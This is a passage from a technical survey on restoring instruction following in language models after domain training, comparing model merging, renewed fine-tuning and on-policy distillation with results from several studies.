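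Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 70.1 on tool use with both SFT and Subspace Tuning, but its IFEval score was 45.7 with SFT and 70.4 with Subspace Tuning. Subspace Tuning's higher IFEval score therefore wasn't just a result of learning less. On science, Subspace Tuning without refreshing scored 0.9 points lower in the domain and 2.4 points higher on IFEval, which looks more like lower domain performance in exchange for better instruction following.

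Penalizing changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights worked badly. In finance training, penalizing departures from the original model's predictions on the training answers left the average of five general tests at 23.2 or lower, compared with 23.6 without the penalty. Marek and colleagues did prevent forgetting with a similar penalty, but they applied it to text that the original model had generated. Applying the penalty to new material may hinder learning without protecting the model's behaviour elsewhere.

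Training on raw documents may also require a higher rank than training on worked solutions. When Biderman and colleagues trained all the weights on code, the changes after 250 million tokens already had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings. They point out that a lower-rank update might still work, since nothing in full training pushes the update toward low rank. Closed-book tests and IFEval, run at several learning rates, could show whether 41 directions in a square matrix are enough to learn a hospital's protocols.

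## Merging the domain-trained model with an instruction-tuned one

The learning rate and LoRA rank limit how far the weights move, but a team has to choose them before training, and a bad choice means training again. Merging limits the movement after training. The team averages the weights of the finished domain model with those of an instruction-tuned one, and trying a different average takes minutes. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either of the two original models. Researchers commonly use Arcee AI's *mergekit* software package to make these merges.

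### Lines and arcs

The simplest merge is linear interpolation, which moves along the straight line between the two models:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{domain}}.$$

The merge coefficient λ is the domain-trained model's share of the merged model, so λ = 0 gives the instruction-tuned model and λ = 1 gives the domain-trained one.

SLERP, which Doll and colleagues used for their German medical models, moves along an arc instead. If $\Omega$ is the angle between the two weight vectors, the merge is

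$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,\theta_{\text{domain}}.$$

Suppose a toy instruction-tuned model has the weights (1, 0) and a domain model has (0, 1), so the angle between them is 90°.

| λ | Linear merge | Length | SLERP merge | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.76 | (0.89, 0.45) | 1.00 |
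| 0.5 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.00 |

If the two parent models' weight vectors have length 1 and point in different directions, a linear merge produces a shorter vector than either parent, because the straight line between them cuts across the unit circle. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) follows the circle instead, so the merged vector keeps a length of 1.

Real pairs of models are much closer together. *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (Ueda, Portet et al., 2025) compares Llama 3 8B with two versions that had continual pre-training, one on mathematics and one on Japanese. The cosine similarities were 0.979 and 0.987, or angles of about 12° and 9°. At 12°, averaging the two models gives a vector only about 0.5% shorter than its parents. Linear merging and SLERP should therefore give nearly the same model at the same λ, unless some layers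 are much further apart than the models as a whole.

### What merging does to each change

When the domain model started from the base model, both parents are the base weights plus a change. One change is $\Delta_{\text{domain}}$, from the documents, and the other is the instruction residual, $\Delta_{\text{instruct}}$. Substituting these into the linear formula gives

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{domain}} + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_{\text{instruct}}.$$

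Adding the full residual keeps both changes whole, but merging shrinks them, and no value of λ avoids this. In the earlier toy example, adding both changes in full gave (1.5, 2.5), while merging with λ = 0.3 gives (1.31, 2.11).

Shrinking the changes isn't always a disadvantage, since two full changes can interfere with each other. Anyone with the base weights can easily test both methods. *The Construction of Instruction-tuned LLMs for Finance without Instruction Data* (2024) used task arithmetic, the same kind of addition, to build a finance model.

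If the domain model was trained from the instruction-tuned model, as is usual when the starting model has no public base version, the merge becomes $\theta_{\text{instruct}} + \lambda\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change in weights from document training. The merge shrinks only this domain change, which also reverses a share $1-\lambda$ of any damage it did to the weights.

### Why a small λ might be enough

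Merging would be of little use if knowledge and damage shrank at the same rate. A simple local model explains why they might not. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the domain-trained and instruction-tuned weights, so that a merge moves the instruction-tuned model by $\lambda\Delta$. Over a short distance, the domain gain is roughly proportional to λ. If the instruction-tuned model is near a minimum of its instruction loss, the earlier expansion puts the rise in that loss at roughly

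$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda^2\,\Delta^\top H \Delta,$$

where $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives. At λ = 0.3, the merge keeps 30% of the gain and only 9% of the loss, because 0.3² = 0.09.

Suppose training on a hospital's protocols adds 20 points on protocol questions and costs 40 points on IFEval. If scores followed the same pattern as the losses, merging would have these effects:

| λ | Gain kept | Loss kept | Protocol questions | IFEval |
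|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% | +6 | −3.6 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | +10 | −10 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 49% | +14 | −19.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | +20 | −40 |

Some theory supports the linear part. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) shows that under standard assumptions one can interpret the change from fine-tuning as an approximate gradient. A small fraction of a gradient step gives the same fraction of its benefit.

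The quadratic estimate fails if the instruction-tuned model isn't near a minimum in the direction of $\Delta$, because the slope term then matters and even a small λ can do noticeable damage. It also fails when the two models' weights are far apart, where the model halfway between them can be worse than both.

Assuming that the gain from document training grows linearly with λ can underestimate or overestimate how much of it a merge keeps. If document training ended near a minimum of its own loss, a quadratic curve around that minimum gives a gain of $1-(1-\lambda)^2$, so λ = 0.3 keeps 51% of it. Recall of a single fact can require a much larger λ. Suppose the original model favours "twelve hours" over "six hours" for an opened vial of velmorin by 2 units of log-probability, and the trained model favours "six hours" by 1. If the difference changes in proportion to λ, the right answer overtakes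 the wrong one only at λ = 0.67, so a merge with λ = 0.3 still gives the wrong answer.

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how scores change along such lines in weight space. They trained five Qwen base models on mathematics, by SFT or reinforcement learning, then multiplied the total weight change by different values of λ, some above 1. They also ran seven general tests, including IFEval.

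For SFT, the best values of λ were below 1 and improved both the mathematics and the general average over the fully trained model, so the gain was not linear in λ. For reinforcement learning, the best values were above 1, and general scores stayed near the base model's even there. Scaling down the change from reinforcement learning would therefore lower mathematical ability without recovering much general ability.

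In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the shape of the curve depends on the training, so λ = 0.3 is only a first guess. Their curves don't show which shape to expect from continual pre-training, because they started from base models and did not train on raw documents.

### A clinical model built on Llama

The most detailed test of merging for instruction following is in *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, by Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florida. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 282 billion tokens of medical papers, clinical guidelines and de-identified hospital notes. They then merged the resulting model, GatorTronLlama, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using both linear merging and SLERP, varying λ in steps of 0.1.

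The study's IFEval score averages the strict prompt-level and strict instruction-level scores, and its medical score averages the scores on ten sets of questions. Its merging weight is the instruction-tuned model's share, so a weight of 0.7 corresponds to λ = 0.3, the domain-trained model's share.

| Model | λ | IFEval | Medical average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 52.5 | 68.5 |
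| SLERP merge | 0.3 | 51.7 | 69.7 |
| GatorTronLlama | 1 | 22.4 | 69.0 |

With λ = 0.3, the merged model kept 98.3% of the chat model's IFEval score and scored slightly higher than both parent models on the medical tests. The highest medical average the researchers highlight was 70.4, from SLERP with λ = 0.6. IFEval scores rose steeply as the instruction-tuned model's share grew, then levelled off or dipped slightly when that share reached 80 to 90%.

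The simple local model predicts these results only roughly. On IFEval, it predicts a loss of 9% of the 30.1-point gap between the parent models, or 2.7 points, but the actual loss was 0.9. On the medical tests, it predicts a gain of 30% of the difference between the parents, which is less than 0.2 points, but the actual gain was 1.2.

However, this isn't a clear example of recovery from forgetting. GatorTronLlama came from a base model without Meta's instruction tuning, so at least part of its low IFEval score reflects behaviour it never learned. The study doesn't give the original base model's IFEval score, so we can't tell how much instruction following the medical training destroyed. The merge clearly gave a domain-trained base model most of the behaviour of a chat model, as adding the residual also does. Lyu and colleagues didn't try adding the residual, so their results can't show which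 method is better.

GatorTronLlama also had little medical advantage to preserve. Before merging, it led the chat model by only half a point, 68.96 against 68.45. Several of the ten question sets are small, and the standard error of the average is probably a little under one point, so the lead could be due to chance. The merged models' larger lead is more promising, but the researchers picked the best values of λ using the same tests, which favours lucky results. The chat model's IFEval score is also low, as it was in Jindal and colleagues' experiments, and a missing chat template is again one possible cause.

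The evidence that merging saves time is more convincing. Producing nine merged models took 40 minutes on one GPU, not counting the tests, while SFT on about 410,000 medical instruction examples took 18 hours and 20 minutes on the same kind of GPU. The comparison excludes the time Meta spent on the instruction tuning that merging reuses, but anyone who downloads the chat model doesn't have to repeat that work.

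Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on five clinical writing tasks, such as summarising hospital stays and listing a patient's active problems. The SLERP merge with λ = 0.6 scored highest on all five, beating the next best model by 0.4 to 1.8 points. With 64 training examples, it wrote radiology summaries about as well as GatorTronLlama did with 256. These scores mostly measure overlap with a reference text, and the researchers acknowledge that clinicians still need to check the facts.

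The linear merge they fine-tuned, with λ = 0.5, did less well. On all five tasks, it scored below the version of GatorTronLlama that had already had medical SFT. On problem lists it scored 31.5, compared with 35.6 for the SLERP merge and 33.1 for GatorTronLlama itself. If the two parents are about as close as those that Ueda and colleagues measured, interpolating along a line instead of an arc shouldn't produce such a gap. The small difference in λ or variation between fine-tuning runs is a more likely cause, and either would make the SLERP merge's lead less certain too.

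### Merging after training a chat model

An older study is closer to a test of forgetting because it started from a finished chat model. *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (2024), by Arcee AI, describes training Llama 3 70B Instruct on company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The released version was trained on 20 billion of a planned 70 billion tokens. Arcee AI then merged it with the original chat model using TIES, a method that keeps only the largest weight changes and drops those whose sign conflicts with the majority's.

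Domain training lowered scores on all four groups of general tests, and merging recovered much of the loss. The merged model predicted the filings slightly less well than the domain-trained model, but better than the original. On financial tasks, merging slightly lowered the near-perfect accuracy in labelling statements as premises or claims, while answers to questions about tables improved noticeably only after the merge.

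The training had also improved the model's predictions of general text, even as its general test scores fell, so next-token loss alone would not have revealed the decline. None of the reported tests measures whether the model obeys constraints, the way IFEval does, so the study gives only indirect evidence that merging restored instruction following.

Doll and colleagues also trained and merged chat models, and their merged 7-billion-parameter models gave wordier answers than the originals. The researchers think the models learned this habit from the medical text and that merging was too weak to undo it.

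### Merging finance models

Merging can help with domain tasks even when neither parent is a chat model. Ueda and colleagues took three public models that other groups had made by continually pre-training the Llama 3 8B base model on finance, mathematics or Japanese. They first merged each with the base model and measured the average score on 18 financial tasks, on which the base model alone scored 24.9.

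| Domain model | Before merging | Best merge with the base model | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35.9 | 36.5 | 0.7 |
| Mathematics | 23.9 | 27.4 | 0.6 |
| Japanese | 25.3 | 26.0 | 0.8 |

All three merged models scored higher than either parent. Ueda and colleagues interpret this as the models recovering general knowledge they had lost during training. They chose λ from nine values using the same tasks, so the smaller gains may come from that selection. The mathematics model's gain of 3.6 points is more convincing.

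Combining the finance and mathematics merges raised the score to 38.9, and adding the Japanese model lowered it to 37.8. With TIES, adding the Japanese model lowered the score much more, from 38.4 to 31.6. In merges of only two models, TIES was less sensitive to its settings than linear addition, but linear addition reached the highest scores.

The average scores also did not show failures on individual questions. One question gave a company's 2018 revenue as $1,114 million and asked for the percentage change if 2019 revenue were $2,000 million. The mathematics merge correctly answered 79.5%. After the researchers combined it with the finance merge, the resulting model rescaled the 2018 figure for no reason and answered 0.81%.

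These best values of λ, from 0.6 to 0.8, are a poor guide for a chat assistant because Ueda and colleagues chose them for financial accuracy and did not test instruction following. The base model could not have contributed much instruction-following ability anyway.

### Unwanted behaviour from merged adapters

A merge can also undo something that instruction tuning suppressed. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, trained two LoRA adapters of rank 16 on Qwen3-14B, one on medical documents and the other on medical instruction examples. Zou then combined them as

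$$W_{\text{merge}} = W_0 + \lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{documents}} + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{SFT}},$$

where $W_0$ is the original weight matrix. Prompts told the merged models to give only the final answer. As λ grew, they increasingly wrote out their reasoning anyway. Instruction-following scores fell while medical scores held steady or rose, and the decline was not steady from one value of λ to the next.

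Zou attributes this to interference between the two adapters, but a simpler explanation is that the SFT adapter trained Qwen3-14B, already a reasoning model that often writes out its reasoning, to stop doing so. Reducing that adapter's share would then weaken that training, whatever the document adapter did. Keeping the SFT adapter at full strength while increasing only the document adapter would distinguish between the two explanations.

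Zou reports 3 to 15 times as much unwanted reasoning in merged models as in models with the SFT adapter alone. But the "merged" model in that calculation has λ = 1, so it contains only the document adapter, and the comparison doesn't measure the effect of merging. Zou also warns that the training data may contain reasoning traces.

Zou also compared the two adapters' weight changes, which is useful for choosing λ. The document adapter's changes were larger than the SFT adapter's in every layer, and the two sets of changes pointed in mostly unrelated directions. The document adapter therefore still moved the weights further at λ = 0.5, where the formula gives both adapters equal shares.

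### When merging fails

Harmon and colleagues concluded that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting, because merging in even a small share of the earlier model lowered the scores of two of the three models they tested. They suspected that the weights had become too different, or that merging only two models at a time was not enough.

This result looks like a contradiction of the others, but the studies merged different things and tested different abilities:

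| Study | Domain training started from | Other parent | Test of instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Base model | Chat model | IFEval |
| Arcee AI's filings model | Chat model | The same chat model | None |
| Doll and colleagues | Chat model | The same chat model | Judged answers, after merging only |
| Ueda and colleagues | Base model | The same base model | None |
| Zou | Reasoning model | SFT adapter on the same model | 500 prompts similar to IFEval |
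| Harmon and colleagues, coding model | Base model | The same base model | None |

The choice of partner model matters most for instruction following. Harmon and colleagues merged a coding model with the base model it came from, and neither was fully instruction-tuned. Their failure on knowledge questions is therefore weak evidence about merging with a chat model. Lyu and colleagues chose a partner that had the ability their original model lacked, and the merged models gained it.

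The distance between the models could explain why the results for knowledge differ. Ueda and colleagues found that the more similar two models were, the more their merge improved on the parents' average. Below a cosine similarity of about 0.978, merged models often did much worse than their better parent. But similarity didn't otherwise predict whether a merge would beat both parents, so it is better used to flag risky merges than to choose λ.

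*MergeBench* (2025) found that smaller merging coefficients caused less forgetting because they kept the merged model closer to its starting weights.

No study in the table reports IFEval scores for all three of the original chat model, the same model after document training, and the merged model. At least these three scores are needed to measure how much of the lost instruction-following ability a merge restores.

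### Choosing λ

Before merging, a team should test both parent models on closed-book questions about the documents, IFEval with the correct chat template, refusals and multi-turn conversations. If the domain-trained model has little more domain knowledge than the chat model, as with GatorTronLlama, a merge has little to preserve. The two models must also meet the same compatibility requirements as for adding a residual. Merges at λ = 0 and λ = 1 should each reproduce the corresponding parent's scores. Checking this catches swapped files and software that defines λ as the other model's weight.

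The next step is to merge with λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. A linear merge is a good default because it has only one setting. SLERP is worth trying if it takes no extra work, but varying λ between layers, as Doll and colleagues did, creates many more combinations to test and makes it more likely that the chosen one scored well by chance. If the base weights are available, the same tests should include the domain model with the full residual added.

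The team should decide how much behaviour it can afford to lose before it looks at the results. Suppose a hospital will accept a loss of up to 3 points on IFEval and 2 points on refusals of harmful requests. These are invented scores for some of its merges:

| λ | Protocol questions | IFEval | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 | 97 |
| 0.2 | 45 | 80 | 97 |
| 0.3 | 49 | 78 | 96 |
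| 0.4 | 54 | 76 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 70 | 88 |
| 1 | 62 | 45 | 70 |

The hospital should choose λ = 0.3, which has the highest protocol score among the values that meet both limits. Averaging the three columns would lead it to choose λ = 0.4, because the 5 extra points on protocol questions would outweigh the extra losses in the other two columns. If the best values are close together, the hospital can also try 0.35.

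The chosen model then needs a final test on questions that were not used to choose it. If nine merges were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 1.5 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 2 points better than it was. The actual inflation is usually smaller because all the merges answer the same questions and tend to share errors.

Someone should also read a sample of answers from the chosen model and both parent models. Earlier merges have produced replies in the wrong language, long-winded answers and reasoning that the prompt forbade, and an average score can miss all of these failures. A short SFT pass after the merge won't necessarily help. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company model that combined three separately trained specialists with SLERP, and such a pass consistently lowered its IFEval score by a small amount.

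If no λ gives a worthwhile gain within the limits, the team can go back to the training run for an earlier or more gently trained version to merge. Otherwise, it has to retrain the domain model to follow instructions.

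## Restoring instruction following by further training

If no merge keeps enough of both abilities, or if the models can't be merged because their weights don't match, a team can train the domain model further on how to respond. The main options are repeated SFT, preference training and on-policy distillation, in which the adapted model answers chat prompts and the original instruction-tuned model scores every token. Each could weaken the newly added domain knowledge.

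| Method | Data needed | Main cost | What it may erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts with complete answers | Producing good answers | Abilities that the answers don't exercise |
| Preference training | Prompts with a better and a worse answer | Producing and judging the pairs | Probably less than SFT |
| On-policy distillation | Prompts, and the original model's weights | Generating answers throughout training and scoring them with a second model | Whatever the adapted model does differently from the original on those prompts |

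### Repeating supervised fine-tuning

Prompts are easy to find in public collections such as Tulu 3, but good answers are scarcer. In the Mix-CPT experiments, every model tuned on open data did worse than the developer's own assistant, so it makes sense to have the original chat model write the answers. Thinking Machines found that answers from Qwen3-8B itself preserved that model's chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B.

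A single round of SFT on a small model takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues' run on about 410,000 medical examples took just over 18 hours on one GPU. Repeating a developer's whole recipe takes far more compute, judging by the 660 billion tokens used in ZAYA1-8B's SFT.

SFT can also damage abilities outside its training data. *Retaining by Doing* trained undamaged chat models on IFEval-style prompts with correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and compared this with GRPO, which trains the model on its own scored answers. The last column averages five other tests of general knowledge, arithmetic puzzles, mathematics and safety.

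| Model | Training | Change on IFEval | Average change on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SFT | +25.2 | −27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GRPO | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | SFT | +24.2 | −5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | GRPO | +17.0 | −0.2 |

With SFT, Llama lost more on the other tests than it gained on IFEval. The high learning rate of 0.0001 may be part of the reason. In a related set of SFT runs, a rate one tenth as high caused less forgetting but never reached the same target score, even with five times as many passes. None of the tests covered recently learned facts, so the loss of domain knowledge from renewed SFT could be larger or smaller than these figures.

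The researchers explain the difference with a simple simulation, in which they represented old abilities and a new task as two bell curves, then fitted a model to the new task's curve. SFT minimises forward KL divergence, which is large when the model gives low probability to something in the target data. Reinforcement learning in effect minimises reverse KL divergence, which is large when the model often produces something that is unlikely under the target.

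When the model was a one-dimensional curve with one peak, it forgot slightly less under forward KL than under reverse KL. With two peaks, which is probably closer to a language model, it forgot less under reverse KL. Forward KL took probability from the old peak to cover the new task, which reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12, while reverse KL moved the second peak and left the old one almost intact. These curves are limited evidence about a network with 8 billion weights, and the researchers say that the theory still needs work.

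Their experiments on real models support the idea that forgetting depends on where the training answers come from. Removing GRPO's penalty for departing from the initial model made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama on IFEval. SFT on correct answers that the model had generated before training still caused severe forgetting, but most of the extra forgetting disappeared when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass.

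Thinking Machines found a similar problem with stored answers. It had Qwen3-32B answer Tulu 3 prompts, then trained the same model on those answers. Every practical learning rate lowered its IFEval score. This is surprising, because for answers $y$ from the current model $\pi_\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

On average, then, training a model on its own answers does not change it, but most batches differ from the average. Suppose a model opens half its replies with "Sure". If three replies in a batch of four open that way, training on the batch makes "Sure" more likely. The model then differs from the one that wrote the stored answers, and Thinking Machines suggests that errors build up from there.

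Fresh answers solve this problem, but a damaged model's answers contain the faults that training is meant to remove. Training therefore needs a signal that identifies which parts of the answers to change.

### Preference training and rewards

A team could also try to restore instruction following with preference training on pairs of answers, for example by treating the original model's answer to each prompt as better and the adapted model's answer as worse. There is little evidence on how well this would repair a model after document training. In Thede and colleagues' tests, DPO caused much less forgetting than SFT but barely changed Olmo 3.1's IFEval score, so it may cause little forgetting without restoring much.

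Reinforcement learning can use a program that checks word counts and formats, and the GRPO results above show that this works on IFEval. However, this method covers only what the program can check, and a model that always breaks a rule never produces a good example to reinforce. The program also scores the answer as a whole, so the score doesn't show which sentence went wrong.

### How on-policy distillation works

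On-policy distillation gives a score for every token. The adapted model is the student and the original instruction-tuned model is the teacher.

1. The student receives a chat prompt, such as "List three side effects of ibuprofen as bullet points and add nothing else."
2. The student writes an answer, including any mistakes it would normally make.
3. The teacher processes the prompt and the student's answer, and calculates the probability it would have given each token. It doesn't write an answer of its own.
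4. For each token, the software subtracts the teacher's log-probability from the student's. A positive result means that the student was more likely than the teacher to write that token.
5. An update makes tokens with positive results less likely and tokens with negative results more likely. The student then answers new prompts with its updated weights.

If $s$ is the prompt plus the answer so far, the expected result at the next token is the reverse KL divergence:

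$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{student}}(v \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid s)},$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose the student has written three bullet points and there are only three ways to continue:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Log of the ratio | Student probability × log |
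|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of turn | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.386 | −0.277 |
| A fourth bullet | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.099 | 0.330 |
| A new paragraph | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.609 | 0.805 |

The divergence is the sum of the last column, about 0.86. One gradient step of length 1 on the raw scores behind the student's probabilities changes those probabilities to about 0.33, 0.30 and 0.37. The student is now more likely to stop, and the divergence falls to about 0.51. It would reach zero only if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's exactly.

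Thinking Machines uses only the token that the student wrote. That token would get a penalty of 1.609 if the student started a new paragraph, or a reward of 1.386 if it stopped. Over many samples, these values average to the same penalty of 0.86. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives: comparing the models over the whole vocabulary, or over only the student's most likely tokens. Comparing more tokens gives more information but takes more memory.

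The teacher scores each token given the tokens before it. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalizes the phrases that begin the mistake but barely penalizes the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from those phrases.

The best compute figures come from training models in mathematics. Thinking Machines cites the Qwen team's report that distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and reached a higher score than reinforcement learning, which took 17,920. Thinking Machines also estimates that distillation needs 9 to 30 times less compute than further SFT, although it extrapolated the SFT figure. Neither comparison measures the compute needed to restore instruction following.

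### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents, then used distillation to restore its instruction following. It started from the version trained on 70% documents and 30% chat data, and used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The prompts came from Tulu 3, as did those in the chat data.

| Model | Company questions | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
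| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

The model scored better on company questions when the mix of documents and chat data had a larger share of documents, but no mix kept its original IFEval score. Training with LoRA didn't either, and the model learned less from the documents.

The distillation stage used no company documents, and its teacher could answer only 18% of the company questions, so the student is unlikely to have learned new facts about the company at this stage. The rise from 36% to 41% more likely means that the student became better at stating facts it had already learned.

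Distillation added only 4 points on IFEval, far fewer than the chat data had already preserved, and part of that gain could be due to chance. The final 2-point difference from the original model is too small to interpret.

Thinking Machines doesn't report what happens when distillation starts from the model at 45%, which would be a much harder test. The experiment also covers only one model and one collection of documents, so it doesn't show how often distillation will work this well. The collection is private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment with the same documents.

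### What distillation may erase

Distillation makes the student more like the teacher, even where the student was better. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning, and distilled it from an earlier version of itself. The student lost all the gains from reinforcement learning. Distilling from a 7-billion-parameter teacher in the same family had almost the same effect, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student.

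The choice of prompts therefore affects how much domain knowledge the student keeps. If a hospital includes questions about its protocols, distillation will pull the student back towards the original model's wrong answers. Thinking Machines avoided this by using general chat prompts. Another safeguard is to keep training on the domain task during distillation, as *Pailitao-MMSearch* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did for a shopping search model at Alibaba.

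Qwen3-0.6B was trained on 800 million examples about products and shoppers' behaviour, with a small share of general conversation. The resulting model was then trained by distillation from the original Qwen3-0.6B, using 2 million examples. The final model's weights are an equal average of the weights before and after distillation.

| Test | Original | After product training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
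| IFEval (strict, whole prompts) | 54.5 | 39.4 | 47.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 55.2 | 16.2 | 32.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 44.6 | 39.2 | 38.6 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 42.6 | 35.8 | 36.9 |

The final model recovered about half the loss on IFEval and slightly less than half in mathematics, but none of the loss in general knowledge. Ye and colleagues took the original model's scores from Qwen's report, so small differences in testing may affect these fractions. They describe the IFEval difference as not statistically significant, but they seem to be comparing the final model with another distillation run, since the 8-point gain over the product-trained model is larger than chance would normally produce.

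The table has no scores for the model after distillation but before averaging, so it is hard to judge the effect of distillation alone. The product tests cover only one version of the model, so they don't show whether distillation weakened what it had learned about products.

In *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) used two teachers to protect domain ability. The original model scored answers to general prompts, and a frozen copy of the specialised model scored answers to domain prompts. They tested this on a role-play model built from Qwen3-4B and a medical reasoning model built from Qwen3-8B. The SFT column shows a simpler alternative, training on answers the two teachers wrote.

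| IFEval score | Original | Specialised | SFT | Ordinary distillation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play model | 83.2 | 67.7 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
| Medical model | 84.7 | 49.0 | 48.6 | 48.1 | 59.9 |

The role-play model recovered most of the instruction following it had lost. The medical model started out following instructions about as poorly as Thinking Machines' documents-only model, and ordinary distillation didn't help it at all. Distillation was only modestly better than SFT for the role-play model and no better for the medical one. Both models kept their domain scores under either distillation method.

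The two teachers' gradients usually pointed in opposing directions, so averaging them cancelled part of each. Chen and colleagues' new method, CaMOPD, instead alternates three updates on general prompts with one on domain prompts. It also drops the answers on which student and teacher already agree most, and doubles the strength of the general signal. In both models, removing these changes one at a time lowered the average general score at each step.

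Even so, the medical model recovered only 11 of the 36 points it had lost. The choice of general prompts can't fully explain this, because the same public collection worked well for the role-play model. Li and colleagues found that distillation works badly when the student and teacher reason differently, even if the teacher is stronger. The medical model had gone through SFT and reinforcement learning on medical reasoning, so it may have reasoned too differently from its teacher, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

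In Li and colleagues' successful runs, the share of tokens that both models ranked among their most likely rose from 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it stayed nearly flat. A team can track this figure during training and stop early if it isn't rising. Li and colleagues also recommend a short round of SFT on the teacher's answers before distillation, to bring the two models closer. The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar order. Earlier stages restored basic instruction following, and distillation from the original Qwen3 on 200,000 general questions then addressed a remaining gap in reasoning.

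### Using distillation to insert documents

Distillation can also teach a model the contents of a document. The teacher is the original model with the document in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) tested whether the student could learn to answer as if the document were in its prompt.

| | Restoring behaviour | Inserting a document |
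|---|---|---|
| Prompts | General chat | Questions about the document |
| Teacher | The original chat model | The same model with the document in its prompt |
| Right token, at the start | Usually fairly likely | Often very unlikely |

The last row explains why reverse KL suits one purpose better than the other. For a token $a$ with student probability $p_a$ and teacher probability $q_a$, the gradient of reverse KL with respect to the token's raw score is

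$$p_a\left[\log\frac{p_a}{q_a} - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right].$$

This gradient is close to zero when $p_a$ is close to zero, however high the teacher's probability for the token. Suppose the next token is either "six" or "twelve", the number of hours after which a nurse can discard an opened vial of velmorin. The teacher, which has the rule in its prompt, gives "six" a probability of 0.9, while the student gives it 0.001. The reverse KL gradient for "six" then has a magnitude of about 0.009, while the forward KL gradient, $p_a - q_a$, has a magnitude of 0.899, about 100 times as large. In the earlier example, reverse KL could quickly raise the probability of the end-of-turn token because the student already gave it 0.2.

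Longer facts pose a second problem. If the right code is ABCD and the student writes X first, the rest of its answer gives it no practice in continuing from A to B. Cho and colleagues demonstrated both problems by teaching a small Qwen model 64 random codes. The student learned slowly with reverse KL, whether the teacher or the student wrote the training answers. Forward KL worked well on the teacher's answers, but on the student's own answers it failed when codes were longer than a few dozen tokens.

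Their method, Adaptive-Policy Distillation (APD), measures the forward divergence $\kappa$ between teacher and student at each token and converts it to a weight

$$g = 1 - e^{-\kappa/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. When $g$ is near 0, the student chooses the next token and training uses reverse KL. When $g$ is near 1, the teacher chooses and training uses forward KL. With $\tau = 0.3$, a divergence of 0.05 gives a weight of 0.15, and a divergence of 2 gives a weight above 0.99.

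Cho and colleagues trained a separate model on each of 20 scientific papers. This table shows average scores on questions about the papers, measured by word overlap with the right answer, and on IFEval, scored strictly per instruction:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: questions | Llama 3.1 8B: IFEval | Qwen3-8B: questions | Qwen3-8B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 82.7 | 15.7 | 87.1 |
| SFT | 48.5 | 74.5 | 37.3 | 82.9 |
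| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 44.2 | 56.0 | 40.9 | 84.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 39.0 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 85.3 |
| APD | 55.8 | 60.5 | 44.2 | 84.4 |

Both models learned the most from APD, but it lowered Llama's IFEval score by 22 points, and the other distillation methods lowered it by similar amounts. SFT lowered it by only 8 points. Qwen's score fell far less with every method, but it fell slightly more with SFT than with distillation, so no method was the safest for both models.

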